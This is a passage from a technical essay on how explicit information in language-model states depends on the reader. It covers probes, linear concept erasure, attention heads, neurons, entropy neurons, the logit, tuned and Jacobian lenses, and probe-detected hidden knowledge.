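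Their most relevant result for reader-relativity concerns a representation they made by mixing the true values of the seven factors, so that each number in the vector was a weighted sum of all seven. For neural network readers, this representation had an explicitness of 1.0, against 0.82 for the raw pixels, because a linear network is enough to undo the mixing. The order reversed for random forests, which combine many decision trees that each test one number in the vector at a time. Their explicitness scores were 0.72 for the mixed values and 0.80 for the pixels. The forests' final error was slightly higher on the pixels, but they needed less capacity to reach it. The same reversal occurred with a second dataset, of rendered images of cars. This is good evidence that a comparison between two states can depend on the kind of reader, though the researchers trained these readers for the purpose.

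The score also depends on how one measures capacity. Tree depth is a natural measure for a random forest, but neural networks have no agreed measure. Eastwood and colleagues counted the parameters that a network had beyond those of a linear reader. This favours long vectors, since a linear reader of a longer vector has more weights. The explicitness was 0.72 when they compressed the photographs into vectors of 10 numbers, and 0.93 when they used 500 numbers. A comparison between a small language model and a large one could have the same bias.

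### Hiding a proposition from every linear reader

A researcher can also change the states until a class of readers gains nothing from them. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that does this for linear readers while changing the states as little as possible. The method relies on a theorem that linear readers can do no better than a constant guess about a fact if and only if the average state is the same for every possible answer. The vector $(a, b)$ already meets this condition, since its average is $(0.5, 0.5)$ both when $p$ is true and when it is false. Adding $ab$ breaks the condition, because the average of $ab$ is 0 when $p$ is true and 0.5 when it is false.

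The method replaces each state $x$ with

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the fact, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. The method then subtracts the result from the original state. For the vector $(a, b, ab)$, this leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged and replaces $ab$ with its best linear estimate from $a$ and $b$, $(a + b)/2 - \tfrac{1}{4}$. The new coordinate has a mean of $\tfrac{1}{4}$ whether $p$ is true or false, so linear readers again gain 0 bits. A reader with a hidden layer can still recover $p$ from $a$ and $b$.

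Erasing one fact can leave others almost untouched. Erasing gender from the language model BERT's vectors for short biographies reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting a person's gender, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Researchers also use erasure to test what a model relies on. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions made no difference.

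The theorem concerns average loss over a whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score may still rank examples better than chance when the averages are equal. It also distinguishes equal averages over the whole dataset from equal averages within each group of examples that share a task label, neither of which guarantees the other. Groups matter for the two-bit vector $(a, b)$ because, among the cases where $a$ is 1, $p$ is true exactly when $b$ is 0, so a linear reader given only those cases gains up to 1 bit. A component that responds only to certain inputs likewise reads only part of the dataset. Usable information therefore depends on the range of inputs as well as the class of readers.

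Nobody has a comparable method for all nonlinear readers. According to *LEACE*, when states are altered to hide a fact from one family of nonlinear readers, another family can often still read it. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a fact from nonlinear readers in general, without destroying much other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a state could contain the fact in encrypted form.

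### Information for bounded observers

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this dependence on the reader beyond probes. It discusses pseudorandom generators, which are programs that expand a short key into a long sequence of digits. The sequence contains no more Shannon information than the key. But if the generator is cryptographically secure, no efficient program without the key can distinguish the sequence from random digits, so almost all of it is unpredictable to any such program.

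Finzi and colleagues define two quantities for an observer with limited computing power. *Time-bounded entropy* is what stays unpredictable for the observer, and *epiplexity* is the structure it can learn. Computation can increase both. In Conway's Game of Life, for instance, simple rules repeatedly update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the rules, but a limited one does better by learning which shapes recur and how they move. It may then learn more structure than the rules contain. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) reports a similar gap in quantum information theory, where a limited observer may be unable to compress a state that has almost no entropy for an unlimited one.

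Epiplexity measures what an observer can learn from a whole dataset, without reference to any particular question. Usable information matches explicitness better because it concerns a specific fact and a specific kind of state.

### Information, usability and use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be potentially usable, meaning it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could exploit, or both. At the third, the state must actually affect what the system does. Each level suits different research, so they don't regard the later ones as better.

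Their example for the second level is the retina. Its output carries information about which objects a person is looking at, which is highly relevant to the person's goals, but the brain has to process the signals further before a linear decoder can read that information. Conversely, the texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain but irrelevant to finding the way out. Of the measures above, mutual information belongs to the first level. Usable information, explicitness scores and linear erasure all concern format, which belongs to the second. The third level needs other evidence, usually from interventions.

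Baker and colleagues add that a complex enough decoder could read an object's identity straight from the retina, and that the average person's brain contains such a decoder. One could say that a person's retina represents object identity for that person but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power, just as an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone who has the key. They conclude that any claim that information is in a usable format depends on assumptions about what the decoder or user can do. This is very close to the definition of "explicit for a reader", though it doesn't specify who the user is.

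With a probe, the researcher makes those assumptions by choosing the class of readers, the limits on their capacity and the dataset. Usable information then gives the score of the best reader in that class, even if the network contains nothing like it. If every neuron in the next layer gives $ab$ a weight of zero, none of them gets any information about $p$ from $(a, b, ab)$, although the usable information for linear readers is still 1 bit. The researcher can narrow the class until it contains only a reader that the network has. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) partly does this by comparing a trained linear probe at each layer with the model's own output matrix, whose weights the researcher does not choose.

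## Attention heads and feed-forward layers as readers

The narrowest class of readers contains a single component of the network, with its trained weights. These weights determine which differences between vectors affect the component, so finding out what it could recover doesn't require fitting a probe. A single attention head or neuron is insensitive to most directions in the residual stream, and these directions differ between components.

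### What one attention head can read

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Since an attention head works with far fewer numbers than the stream contains, two heads can use separate parts of the stream and hardly interact.

An attention head multiplies the vector at the receiving position $i$ by the query matrix $W_Q$. It multiplies the vector at a source position $j$ separately by the key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$. In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices turns 768 numbers into 64.

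Adding a vector $\delta$ to $\hat{x}_j$ leaves the head's output at every later position unchanged if $W_K\delta = 0$ and $W_V\delta = 0$. Each condition is 64 equations in 768 unknowns, so at least 768 − 128 = 640 independent directions satisfy both. The head's output at later positions therefore depends on at most 128 of the 768 dimensions at a source position. At position $j$ itself, the head also computes a query from $\hat{x}_j$, which can raise the total to 192. These counts ignore normalisation.

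Suppose the vectors for capitals differ from those for other cities only by an added vector $c$. If one head's value matrix maps $c$ to a clearly non-zero vector, the 64 numbers in its value vector will separate capitals from other cities. If another head in the same layer has key and value matrices that both map $c$ to zero, its output will be the same whether or not the city is a capital. Although both heads receive the same vector, the city's status is explicit only in the first head's values.

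Real vectors differ in many ways at once, so a more general condition is useful. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average normalised vectors for capitals and for other cities. By the theorem behind linear erasure, a linear reader of a head's values gains nothing about capital status exactly when

$$W_V(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0$$

Few heads are likely to meet this condition by accident. A random direction keeps, on average, 64/768 or one twelfth of its squared length within the 64 dimensions that a value matrix preserves. A head unrelated to capitals will therefore usually still pick up a weak trace of $c$, mixed with everything else it reads. So for real heads, explicitness is usually a matter of degree. It may also matter that the values of a layer's 12 heads could together preserve the entire vector, since 12 × 64 = 768, even though each head discards most of it.

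One can also break down the score $s_{ij}$ that position $i$ gives to position $j$ before the softmax. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, rewrite a head's query and key matrices as a set of paired directions:

$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_{k} \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot \hat{x}_i)(v_k\cdot \hat{x}_j)$$

Each term multiplies one number from the receiving position by one from the source position, and each head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 terms. To find which ones matter on a particular prompt, Franco and colleagues removed the contributions of earlier components along these directions, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention to a given token fell below a threshold. Across three tasks, most of the contributions they identified used a single direction. So although a head's attention can depend on as many as 64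 terms, it often depends on very few at a time.

### Addresses and contents

Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head takes information from is completely separable from what it takes. They suggest running the model twice, first to record every head's attention weights and then with those weights held fixed. In a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, the scores for the next token in the second run depend linearly on the input tokens. The keys can therefore respond to one feature of a vector while the values respond to another. The head uses the first feature as an *address*, which affects how much it takes from a position, and the second as *content*, which it copies.

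Induction heads let a model copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Suppose a text contains "Ruth Lake" and later "Ruth" again. A head in an earlier layer adds to the vector at "Lake" the information that the previous token was "Ruth". At the second "Ruth", the induction head's query matches that information in the key at "Lake". The head then copies "Lake" through its values, which raises the score of "Lake" as the next token. The induction head recovers the proposition that "Ruth" came before "Lake" in a single step, but uses it only to select which position to attend to. A probe trained on the head's output might not detect that proposition.

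Comparing queries with keys also lets a head detect things that no linear reader could. Let $a$ be a bit at the receiving position and $b$ a bit at the source position, and let $p$ again be the proposition that exactly one of them is 1. A linear reader gains no information about $p$ from $a$ and $b$. But if a head's query contains the number $2a - 1$ and its key contains $1 - 2b$ in the same place, their product is 1 when $p$ is true and −1 when it is false. The head will then attend more to positions where $b$ differs from $a$. However, a head can't use its keys to read a feature that is the same at every position, such as the whole text being in French, because the feature adds the same amount to all the scores from a given position and the softmax cancels it out.

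Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well the weights of earlier components fit those of later ones, for every possible pair in seven models. The measure compares the directions in which the earlier component writes with those from which the later one reads, and weights each direction by its strength. For pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, Wang counted how many fitted better or worse than randomly oriented heads would, by at least two standard deviations:

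| The later head reads through | Better fit than chance | Worse fit than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

Later heads tend to use the output of earlier heads to choose where to attend, rather than as content to pass on. For values, all seven models had more head pairs that fit worse than chance than pairs that fit better, and Wang does not settle why. At chance level, an unrelated head picks up a weak trace of everything, but most heads are far from that level. In two models with training records, the close fits appeared within the first thousand training steps and the poor fits only later, which suggests that training reduces what some heads receive from others. These figures describe what the weights permit, however, and a channel between two heads may carry little on ordinary text.

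Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied what queries and keys match on. They averaged the query-key products for keys that matched a query in one respect, did the same for keys that differed in that respect, and took the difference between the two averages. In Llama 3.1-8B, they studied heads that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, took up only one dimension of the keys. Swapping the keys' components in these five dimensions moved much of the attention from one item to another, such as from a fruit to an animal. Swapping five random dimensions moved much less.

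Lee and colleagues also used prompts that list nine objects and the box each is in, then ask where one of them is. Some heads found the right box partly by the object's place in the order, which took up two or three dimensions, and partly by the object's identity, which took up nine or ten. Exchanging both components moved most of the attention to the wrong box, but some stayed on the right one. The method can find only features that a researcher thinks of in advance, so the remaining attention may depend on features that nobody has looked for.

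### From an address to an answer

An attention head can copy information as content that a later head then uses as an address. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. They propose that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. To answer the question, attention heads use the marks for the character and the container to find the right drink, and copy its mark ("second drink") to the last position. Later heads use this mark as a query to find the drink's position, and copy the drink itself.

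To test this, Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at the last position in one story with the corresponding vector from another. In the first story the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In the second story the right answer was tea, which came first. If the vector already contained the answer, the model should now answer "tea". It did so in all 80 cases when they replaced the vector after layer 56. But when they replaced it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. In these layers the vector evidently contained only "first drink", which later layers used to select beer from the first story.

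This is perhaps the clearest evidence that a model can use a state as an address without using it as content. Which component reads the state is less clear. The main experiments replaced the whole vector at a position, or a selected part of it, so the results reflect everything that happens in later layers. Attention heads must be involved, because only they move information between positions, but the experiments don't identify individual heads.

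In smaller models, researchers have traced such signals to particular heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found the heads responsible for this completion. One head detects that a name has occurred twice. Several *inhibition heads* read its result and write a signal that makes a later *mover head* attend less to the repeated name. The mover head then copies the other name to the output.

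Merullo and colleagues split each inhibition head's output into 64 parts, each along a single direction. One or two parts fitted the mover head's query weights much better than the others did. Removing the best-fitting part from one head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%. Using 200 sentences, they then replaced one inhibition head's output with a vector along the best-fitting part's direction and varied the vector's size. Scaling the vector down made the mover head avoid the first name, and scaling it up made the head avoid the second, whichever name was repeated. So the signal indicates a name's position, while the name itself, "Mary", reaches the output through the mover head's values.

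The inhibition signal is only part of the explanation. Exchanging it between paired sentences removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the right name but reversed the preference in only 35% of cases. Merullo and colleagues found no comparably narrow channel from the head that records the previous token to the keys of an induction head. Yet Wang's measure, which takes all directions together, ranks that head as the best-fitting source for the keys of every induction head in GPT-2 small. The two results are compatible if the previous-token signal uses many directions. This would be plausible because that signal has to distinguish 50,257 possible tokens, while the inhibition signal only has to distinguish a few positions.

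The signal has the kind of mapping rule that Millikan's theory requires for the mover head to count as a consumer, rather than as something that merely responds to the signal. When Merullo and colleagues used longer lists and varied the signals of three inhibition heads together, different regions of the resulting three-dimensional space corresponded to the first item, the second, and so on. The signal can be wrong, in which case the mover head copies the wrong item. With around nine or ten items, the regions became small and broke up, and the model made more mistakes. Moving the signal into the right region raised the model's accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%.

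On Millikan's theory, the signal "avoid the first name" has a propositional content even if it is an instruction and instructions are neither true nor false. Its content comes from the condition under which avoiding the first name helps, which is that the first name is the one that has been repeated.

The evidence about training history is weaker. A function has to come from what the heads did during training, and GPT-2 saw few sentences about John and Mary. Merullo and colleagues did find the inhibition heads active on ordinary web text, mainly in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. This is the right kind of evidence, but they didn't show that the signal reduced prediction error on such text. For the model in the drinks experiments, Prakash and colleagues offer only a plausible reason training would favour the mechanism. The model processes the story before the question,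 so it helps to store information with a label that later heads can find.

### A head that lowers the predictions it reads

There is much better evidence about what L10H7, a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, does on ordinary text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) give the example "All's fair in love and". The next word should be "war", but earlier layers raise the score of "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. L10H7 reads this prediction at the last position through its query, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers that score.

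McDougall and colleagues first tested this on the weights alone. They used the output head's vector for each token as the query and a processed version of the token's input vector as the key. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key belonged to the same token. The match was much weaker when they used input vectors on both sides, which suggests that the attention head doesn't just match similar vectors, even though GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input table and its output head. When the attention head attends to a token, it mostly lowers that token's score. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

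To measure how much of L10H7's behaviour this explains, they deleted everything the head does except lower the scores of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting. On a large sample of web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Few other components have an explanation that accounts for so much of their behaviour on ordinary text.

Calling L10H7 a consumer of the prediction is odd, though, because a consumer should succeed when the state it acts on is true. If the content of the state at the last position is that the next word is "love", then L10H7 reduces the model's error when this is false and increases it when it is true, while the output head does the opposite. So either L10H7 is only a reader of this state, or the state has a different content for L10H7, for example that earlier layers have rated "love" too highly. The second option would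 resemble the case of the two monkey troops, where the same call means a leopard to one troop and an eagle to the other, except that both consumers would be in the same network.

Deciding between these options requires knowing why training produced the head, which McDougall and colleagues say they don't know. They suggest that such heads may reduce overconfidence, since removing L10H7's direct effect on the output leaves the model slightly underconfident instead of overconfident. The heads may also form to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or to compensate for GPT-2's shared matrix, which makes each token slightly predict itself. Similar heads also occur in models with separate matrices, however. These explanations imply different conditions for success and therefore different contents. McDougall and colleagues propose looking at saved copies of a model from the period when the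 heads first form. Their uncertainty illustrates Millikan's distinction between what a thing does and what it is for, because they can explain most of what L10H7 does but not what its function is.

The same work compares readers directly. When the mover heads are deleted in the John and Mary sentences, L10H7 and another head like it suppress the correct name less, while some *backup heads* start to copy it. McDougall and colleagues split the mover heads' output into the part that lies along the output head's vector for the name and the remainder. Removing the part along that vector made little difference to most backup heads but did affect L10H7 and its counterpart, though it did not account for their whole response. A researcher who looked only at that direction would correctly conclude that the output head can read the predicted name there, but would learn almost nothing about what most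 backup heads respond to.

### What a neuron reads

A neuron in a feed-forward layer reads much less than a head does, because its output depends only on the weighted sum $u\cdot\hat{x}_i + b$. Changes to $\hat{x}_i$ in the 767 of 768 dimensions perpendicular to $u$ leave the output unchanged. The neuron can respond to information from other positions only after an attention head has moved that information to position $i$.

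The neuron then applies a function to this sum that works roughly like a threshold and also discards information. In the two-bit example, one neuron computes $a + b - 1$ and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output is positive only when both bits are 1, so the proposition that both are 1 is explicit for it. But the proposition that $a$ is 1 is not explicit for it, because the neuron receives the same sum when only $a$ is 1 as when only $b$ is. A second neuron with weight on $a$ alone could recover $a$ from the same vector.

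The feed-forward layer as a whole has 3,072 neurons, four times the number of dimensions in the stream, so at least one neuron is likely to read any given direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine (a measure of alignment from −1 to 1) of about 0.04 in size. Adding $c$, again the vector that distinguishes capitals, will therefore usually shift almost every neuron's weighted sum a little, even if it doesn't push any of them across its threshold. It would be misleading to call the city's status explicit for all of these neurons just because it affects them. A neuron recovers the status only if capitals and other cities mostly fall on different sides of its threshold, or at least produce clearly different outputs.

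Some neurons write in directions that match what later neurons read much more closely than chance would predict. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in which one could read what the other writes. If their directions were random, about 14 pairs would have a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value, but Wang found 140,927. On ordinary text, the activations of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. So a later neuron can read an earlier neuron's result almost directly from the residual stream, without another component converting it first.

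A component can read a state without being a consumer of its content. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons write nearly the opposite of the direction they read, and suggest that these neurons may free up space in the stream by deleting information that other components have left there. If they are right, such a neuron has a function, and it must detect a state to delete it. But the deletion succeeds when later layers no longer need the state, whether or not the state matches the world, so the neuron would not be a consumer of the state's content.

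### Whether one head is the right unit

Franco and colleagues found that a head's job as a reader can vary with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the same heads received systematically different signals depending on the order of the names in sentences like the one about John and Mary. When they translated the task into other languages, the model reused many of the same heads, but the signals were often specific to a language. They also had a language model write a short description of each signal. By their test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a usable description, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. These figures may be too high, because the test required only that a description fit a signal's strongest examples better than it fit random text.

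Several heads can also share a job. Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by how well their weights fit together, and one group of 30 contained all five known induction heads. Replacing the outputs of those five with constants removed 60.8% of the model's ability to copy from earlier in a text. Replacing the outputs of all 30 removed 94.7%, although each of the other 25 had little effect on its own.

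*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small language model into many simple pieces, rather than treating heads as units. Only a few pieces are needed for any one input, and each reads one direction and writes one direction. In the attention layers, a piece typically spans several heads. For instance, one query piece responds to certain verbs like "is", and together with a key piece it detects the word "it" followed by such a verb. The model does this with parts of several heads at once, so asking which head reads the "it" would divide up a single operation.

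Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They point out that biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to understand. The lack of a single correct division would be less of a problem for explicitness than for function. A researcher can choose a head, a neuron or a piece of several heads as the reader, as long as the choice is clear, and the reader's weights determine which states it can distinguish. But a consumer must be a part that training shaped because of what it did, and a part that a researcher has marked out for convenience may have no such history.

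## The output head and readers outside the network

It is easier to say where the output head begins and ends than to do the same for a group of attention heads that share a job. It is a single matrix, $W_U$, and training shaped it by how well it predicted the next token. If $x$ is the vector that the last layer leaves at the last position, and $w_t$ is the matrix's row for token $t$, that token's score and probability are

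$$z_t = w_t \cdot \operatorname{norm}(x), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The output head therefore acts as one linear reader for each token in the vocabulary. Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others.

The output head is arguably the reader that matters most. A language model acts only by producing tokens, and only the output head turns internal states into token probabilities. A state that doesn't affect any vector the output head reads can't affect what the model does. Training also depends on the output head, since the error reaches every other component through $W_U$.

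But the output head scores tokens. The row for "Paris" gives a high score after "The capital of France is", after "The Louvre is in", and after a request to repeat the word "Paris". If the vectors for these three texts have the same product with that row, "Paris" gets the same score each time, although only the first text is about capitals. So the output head recovers something closer to "say Paris" than to "Paris is the capital of France". A person reading the output gets the rest from the prompt, much as the listener in Strawson's example gets it from the situation. The score for "Yes" after the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" is closer to a verdict on the proposition, but the same row scores "Yes" as an answer to every other question.

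The output head's position at the end of the network also doesn't show that it is the only user. All human speech passes through the nerves that move the tongue and lips, but we don't conclude that speakers explicitly represent only tongue and lip movements.

### A coordinate with no score of its own

The output head's probabilities can depend on parts of the vector that its matrix maps to zero. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, whose rows in the matrix are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and that normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared numbers). GPT-2 also subtracts the average first, which doesn't matter here.

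| Last vector | Root mean square | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1.29 | 1.55 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| (2, 1, 4) | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

Both rows have a zero in the third position, so the third coordinate adds nothing to either score. But it makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the other two coordinates and the gap between the scores. A remains the more probable option, but its probability falls towards 0.5 as the third coordinate grows.

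Suppose the third coordinate carries the information that the current prediction is unreliable. The output depends on this coordinate, but it would be a stretch to say the output head recovers the information. The vectors (2, 1, 4) and (4, 2.92, 0) give the same two probabilities, so the output could reflect either an unreliable prediction or a close contest between A and B. Changing the third coordinate from 4 to −4 also leaves the output the same. A neuron with weight on the third coordinate could distinguish all of these cases.

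Real models use this mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies *entropy neurons*, which sit in the final layer and have large output weights but hardly affect any particular token's score. In GPT-2 small, these neurons write almost exclusively in about a dozen of the 768 directions, which the output matrix shrinks almost to zero. Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured how much the model's loss on web text changed, then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the effect of six entropy neurons much smaller, so most of their influence came from rescaling the vector. The paper reports entropy neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion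 parameters.

Researchers often measure what a component contributes by multiplying its output by $W_U$, but Stolfo and colleagues point out that this method would have missed the effect.

Entropy neurons also have a fairly clear condition for success. Those that lower the model's confidence improve its performance when its prediction is wrong and worsen it when the prediction is right. On Millikan's theory, their signal could therefore have the content that the current prediction is less reliable than its score suggests. The consumer would be normalisation and the output matrix together. Training seems to have fitted the neurons and this consumer to each other, since the neurons write in directions where the output matrix has almost no weight. If so, the signal has a propositional content that its consumer responds to correctly but could not pass on to anything else.

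### Applying the output head to earlier layers

A researcher can also apply the output head to a vector it never normally receives. The *logit lens* takes the vector $x_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ and computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(x_\ell)\big)$$

Applying the output head to the activations of an intermediate layer gives the probabilities that the model would produce if all later layers added nothing, according to the explainer *J-Space*. The result is usually meaningless in early layers and often close to the model's final prediction in late layers.

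The two-token example shows one reason for this. Suppose a middle layer produces the vector (0, 0, 3), and a later layer copies the third coordinate onto the first, which gives (3, 0, 3). The final vector gives A a probability of 0.77, but the logit lens at the middle layer gives both tokens 0.5. The middle layer already contains the information that decides between A and B, but in a direction that doesn't affect the output head's scores. A *tuned lens* corrects for this by adding a linear map at each layer, trained to make the lens match the model's final probabilities. Here the map could copy the third coordinate onto the first and recover A from (0, 0, 3).

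If the logit lens fails to recover a proposition at some layer, the proposition isn't explicit at that layer for the output head. It may still be present, and later layers may still be able to read it. If the tuned lens recovers the proposition, the output head could read it with the help of a linear map that the network may not have.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example of a state that takes the form of a particular output token only late in the network. They ran Llama-3 on 1,000 passages of Chinese text and used the logit lens to compare the next Chinese token with its English translation. Neither was readable in the early layers. From layer 17 until layer 31, almost the end of the network, the English token scored higher, although the model was about to output Chinese. A Chinese-dominant model showed the reverse pattern when given English text.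 The middle layers evidently don't yet contain "output this Chinese token". But this doesn't show that they contain "output this English token", since the model doesn't go on to output it.

A third model, BLOOM, is a clearer example. Its training data was more evenly mixed across languages, and the logit lens mostly returned symbols with no clear meaning when applied to its middle layers. Yet translations of the same sentence still had similar vectors in those layers. A reader that compared vectors could therefore identify sentences with the same meaning where the output head would recover almost nothing.

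The tuned lens has a different problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reports that it tends to "skip ahead" to the model's answer when the model needs an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, its training favors showing "8" over "spider" when it can show "8".

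The Anthropic researchers replaced the trained map with one computed from the network itself:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative describes how a small change to the vector at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ changes the final vector at the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged this derivative over a thousand texts, so the resulting matrix $J_\ell$ reflects what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The *Jacobian lens* applies the output head to $J_\ell x_\ell$, and setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. On the sentence about webs, the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

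In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers and then, in the last few, the next token, "edly". The output head in its normal place reads only "edly". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that we should expect a model to keep intermediate steps as directions in the residual stream anyway, perhaps without all the properties the researchers attribute to them. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the comparison between the lenses.

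The lenses used to read a network also keep changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped the vectors at each layer into clusters, computed a map for each cluster, and combined these maps with weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor results. The new lens is still a single linear map per layer, but it shows intermediate steps more reliably than the older one. A researcher who failed to find an intermediate step with the older lens might have called it inexplicit at that layer, and would have to change that verdict if the new lens showed the step, even though the model was the same.

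Anthropic's researchers also found that a model can represent the same content in separate forms for separate uses. They split the model's average vector for a concept into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part carried only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers used it to replace the item that the model had been asked to think of, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder. Some advantage is expected, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on output. More surprisingly, the effect didn't extend to every task. With eight short passages, the researchers replaced the lens direction for the passage's language with that for another language, such as French for Spanish. The model then named the wrong language, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor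 Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. So the model's ability to continue a Spanish text in Spanish doesn't depend on the form it uses to name the language.

### Hidden knowledge

If explicitness depends on the reader, a probe could easily read the right answer from a model's internal states even when the model answers wrongly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, artists' record labels and book authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, had another language model mark them as right or wrong, and added the right answer if it had not come up.

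They define knowledge relative to a *scoring method* $S$, which is any way of using the model to score a proposed answer. The degree of knowledge for a question is the share of pairs, each with one right answer $a$ and one wrong answer $\tilde a$, in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of such pairs and $q$ is the question. Some methods used only the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for the word "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method applied a linear probe, trained on other questions, to the model's state after it had read the question and a proposed answer.

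For example, they asked Google's Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
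| Probability of "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. A random scorer would order these six answers perfectly one time in fifteen, so a single question is weak evidence. But the probe did better than every output-based method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it beat the best of them by 40% in relative terms, with a range from 57% for Gemma to 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. This fell to 7.2% under stricter conditions, which included the model having a probability below 1% of producing the right answer.

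These results fit reader-relativity well, since Gekhman and colleagues had to name a scoring method before they could say how much a model knows. However, the probe reads a state that the model forms after being given "Volvo Buses" as an answer. The correctness of the answer may be explicit in this state for a linear reader even if nothing similar is explicit when the model has only the question. The cases where the model never generates the right answer are therefore evidence of a gap between judging an answer and producing it, not of an answer that is already explicit in the network but that the output head fails to read.

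Asking the model whether an answer is true removes much of this difference, because the model's input then includes the same answer. The probability of "True" was always the best of the output-based methods, but the probe still outperformed it. The remaining advantage might come partly from training, since the researchers fitted the probe to labelled right and wrong answers to these kinds of question but left the output head's weights unchanged.

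### Readers that produce text

A probe predicts only the property that a researcher trained it to predict. Newer tools use a language model as the reader. For instance, *LatentQA* describes a decoder trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's internal activity. Training such a decoder requires examples for which the researcher already knows the right answer.

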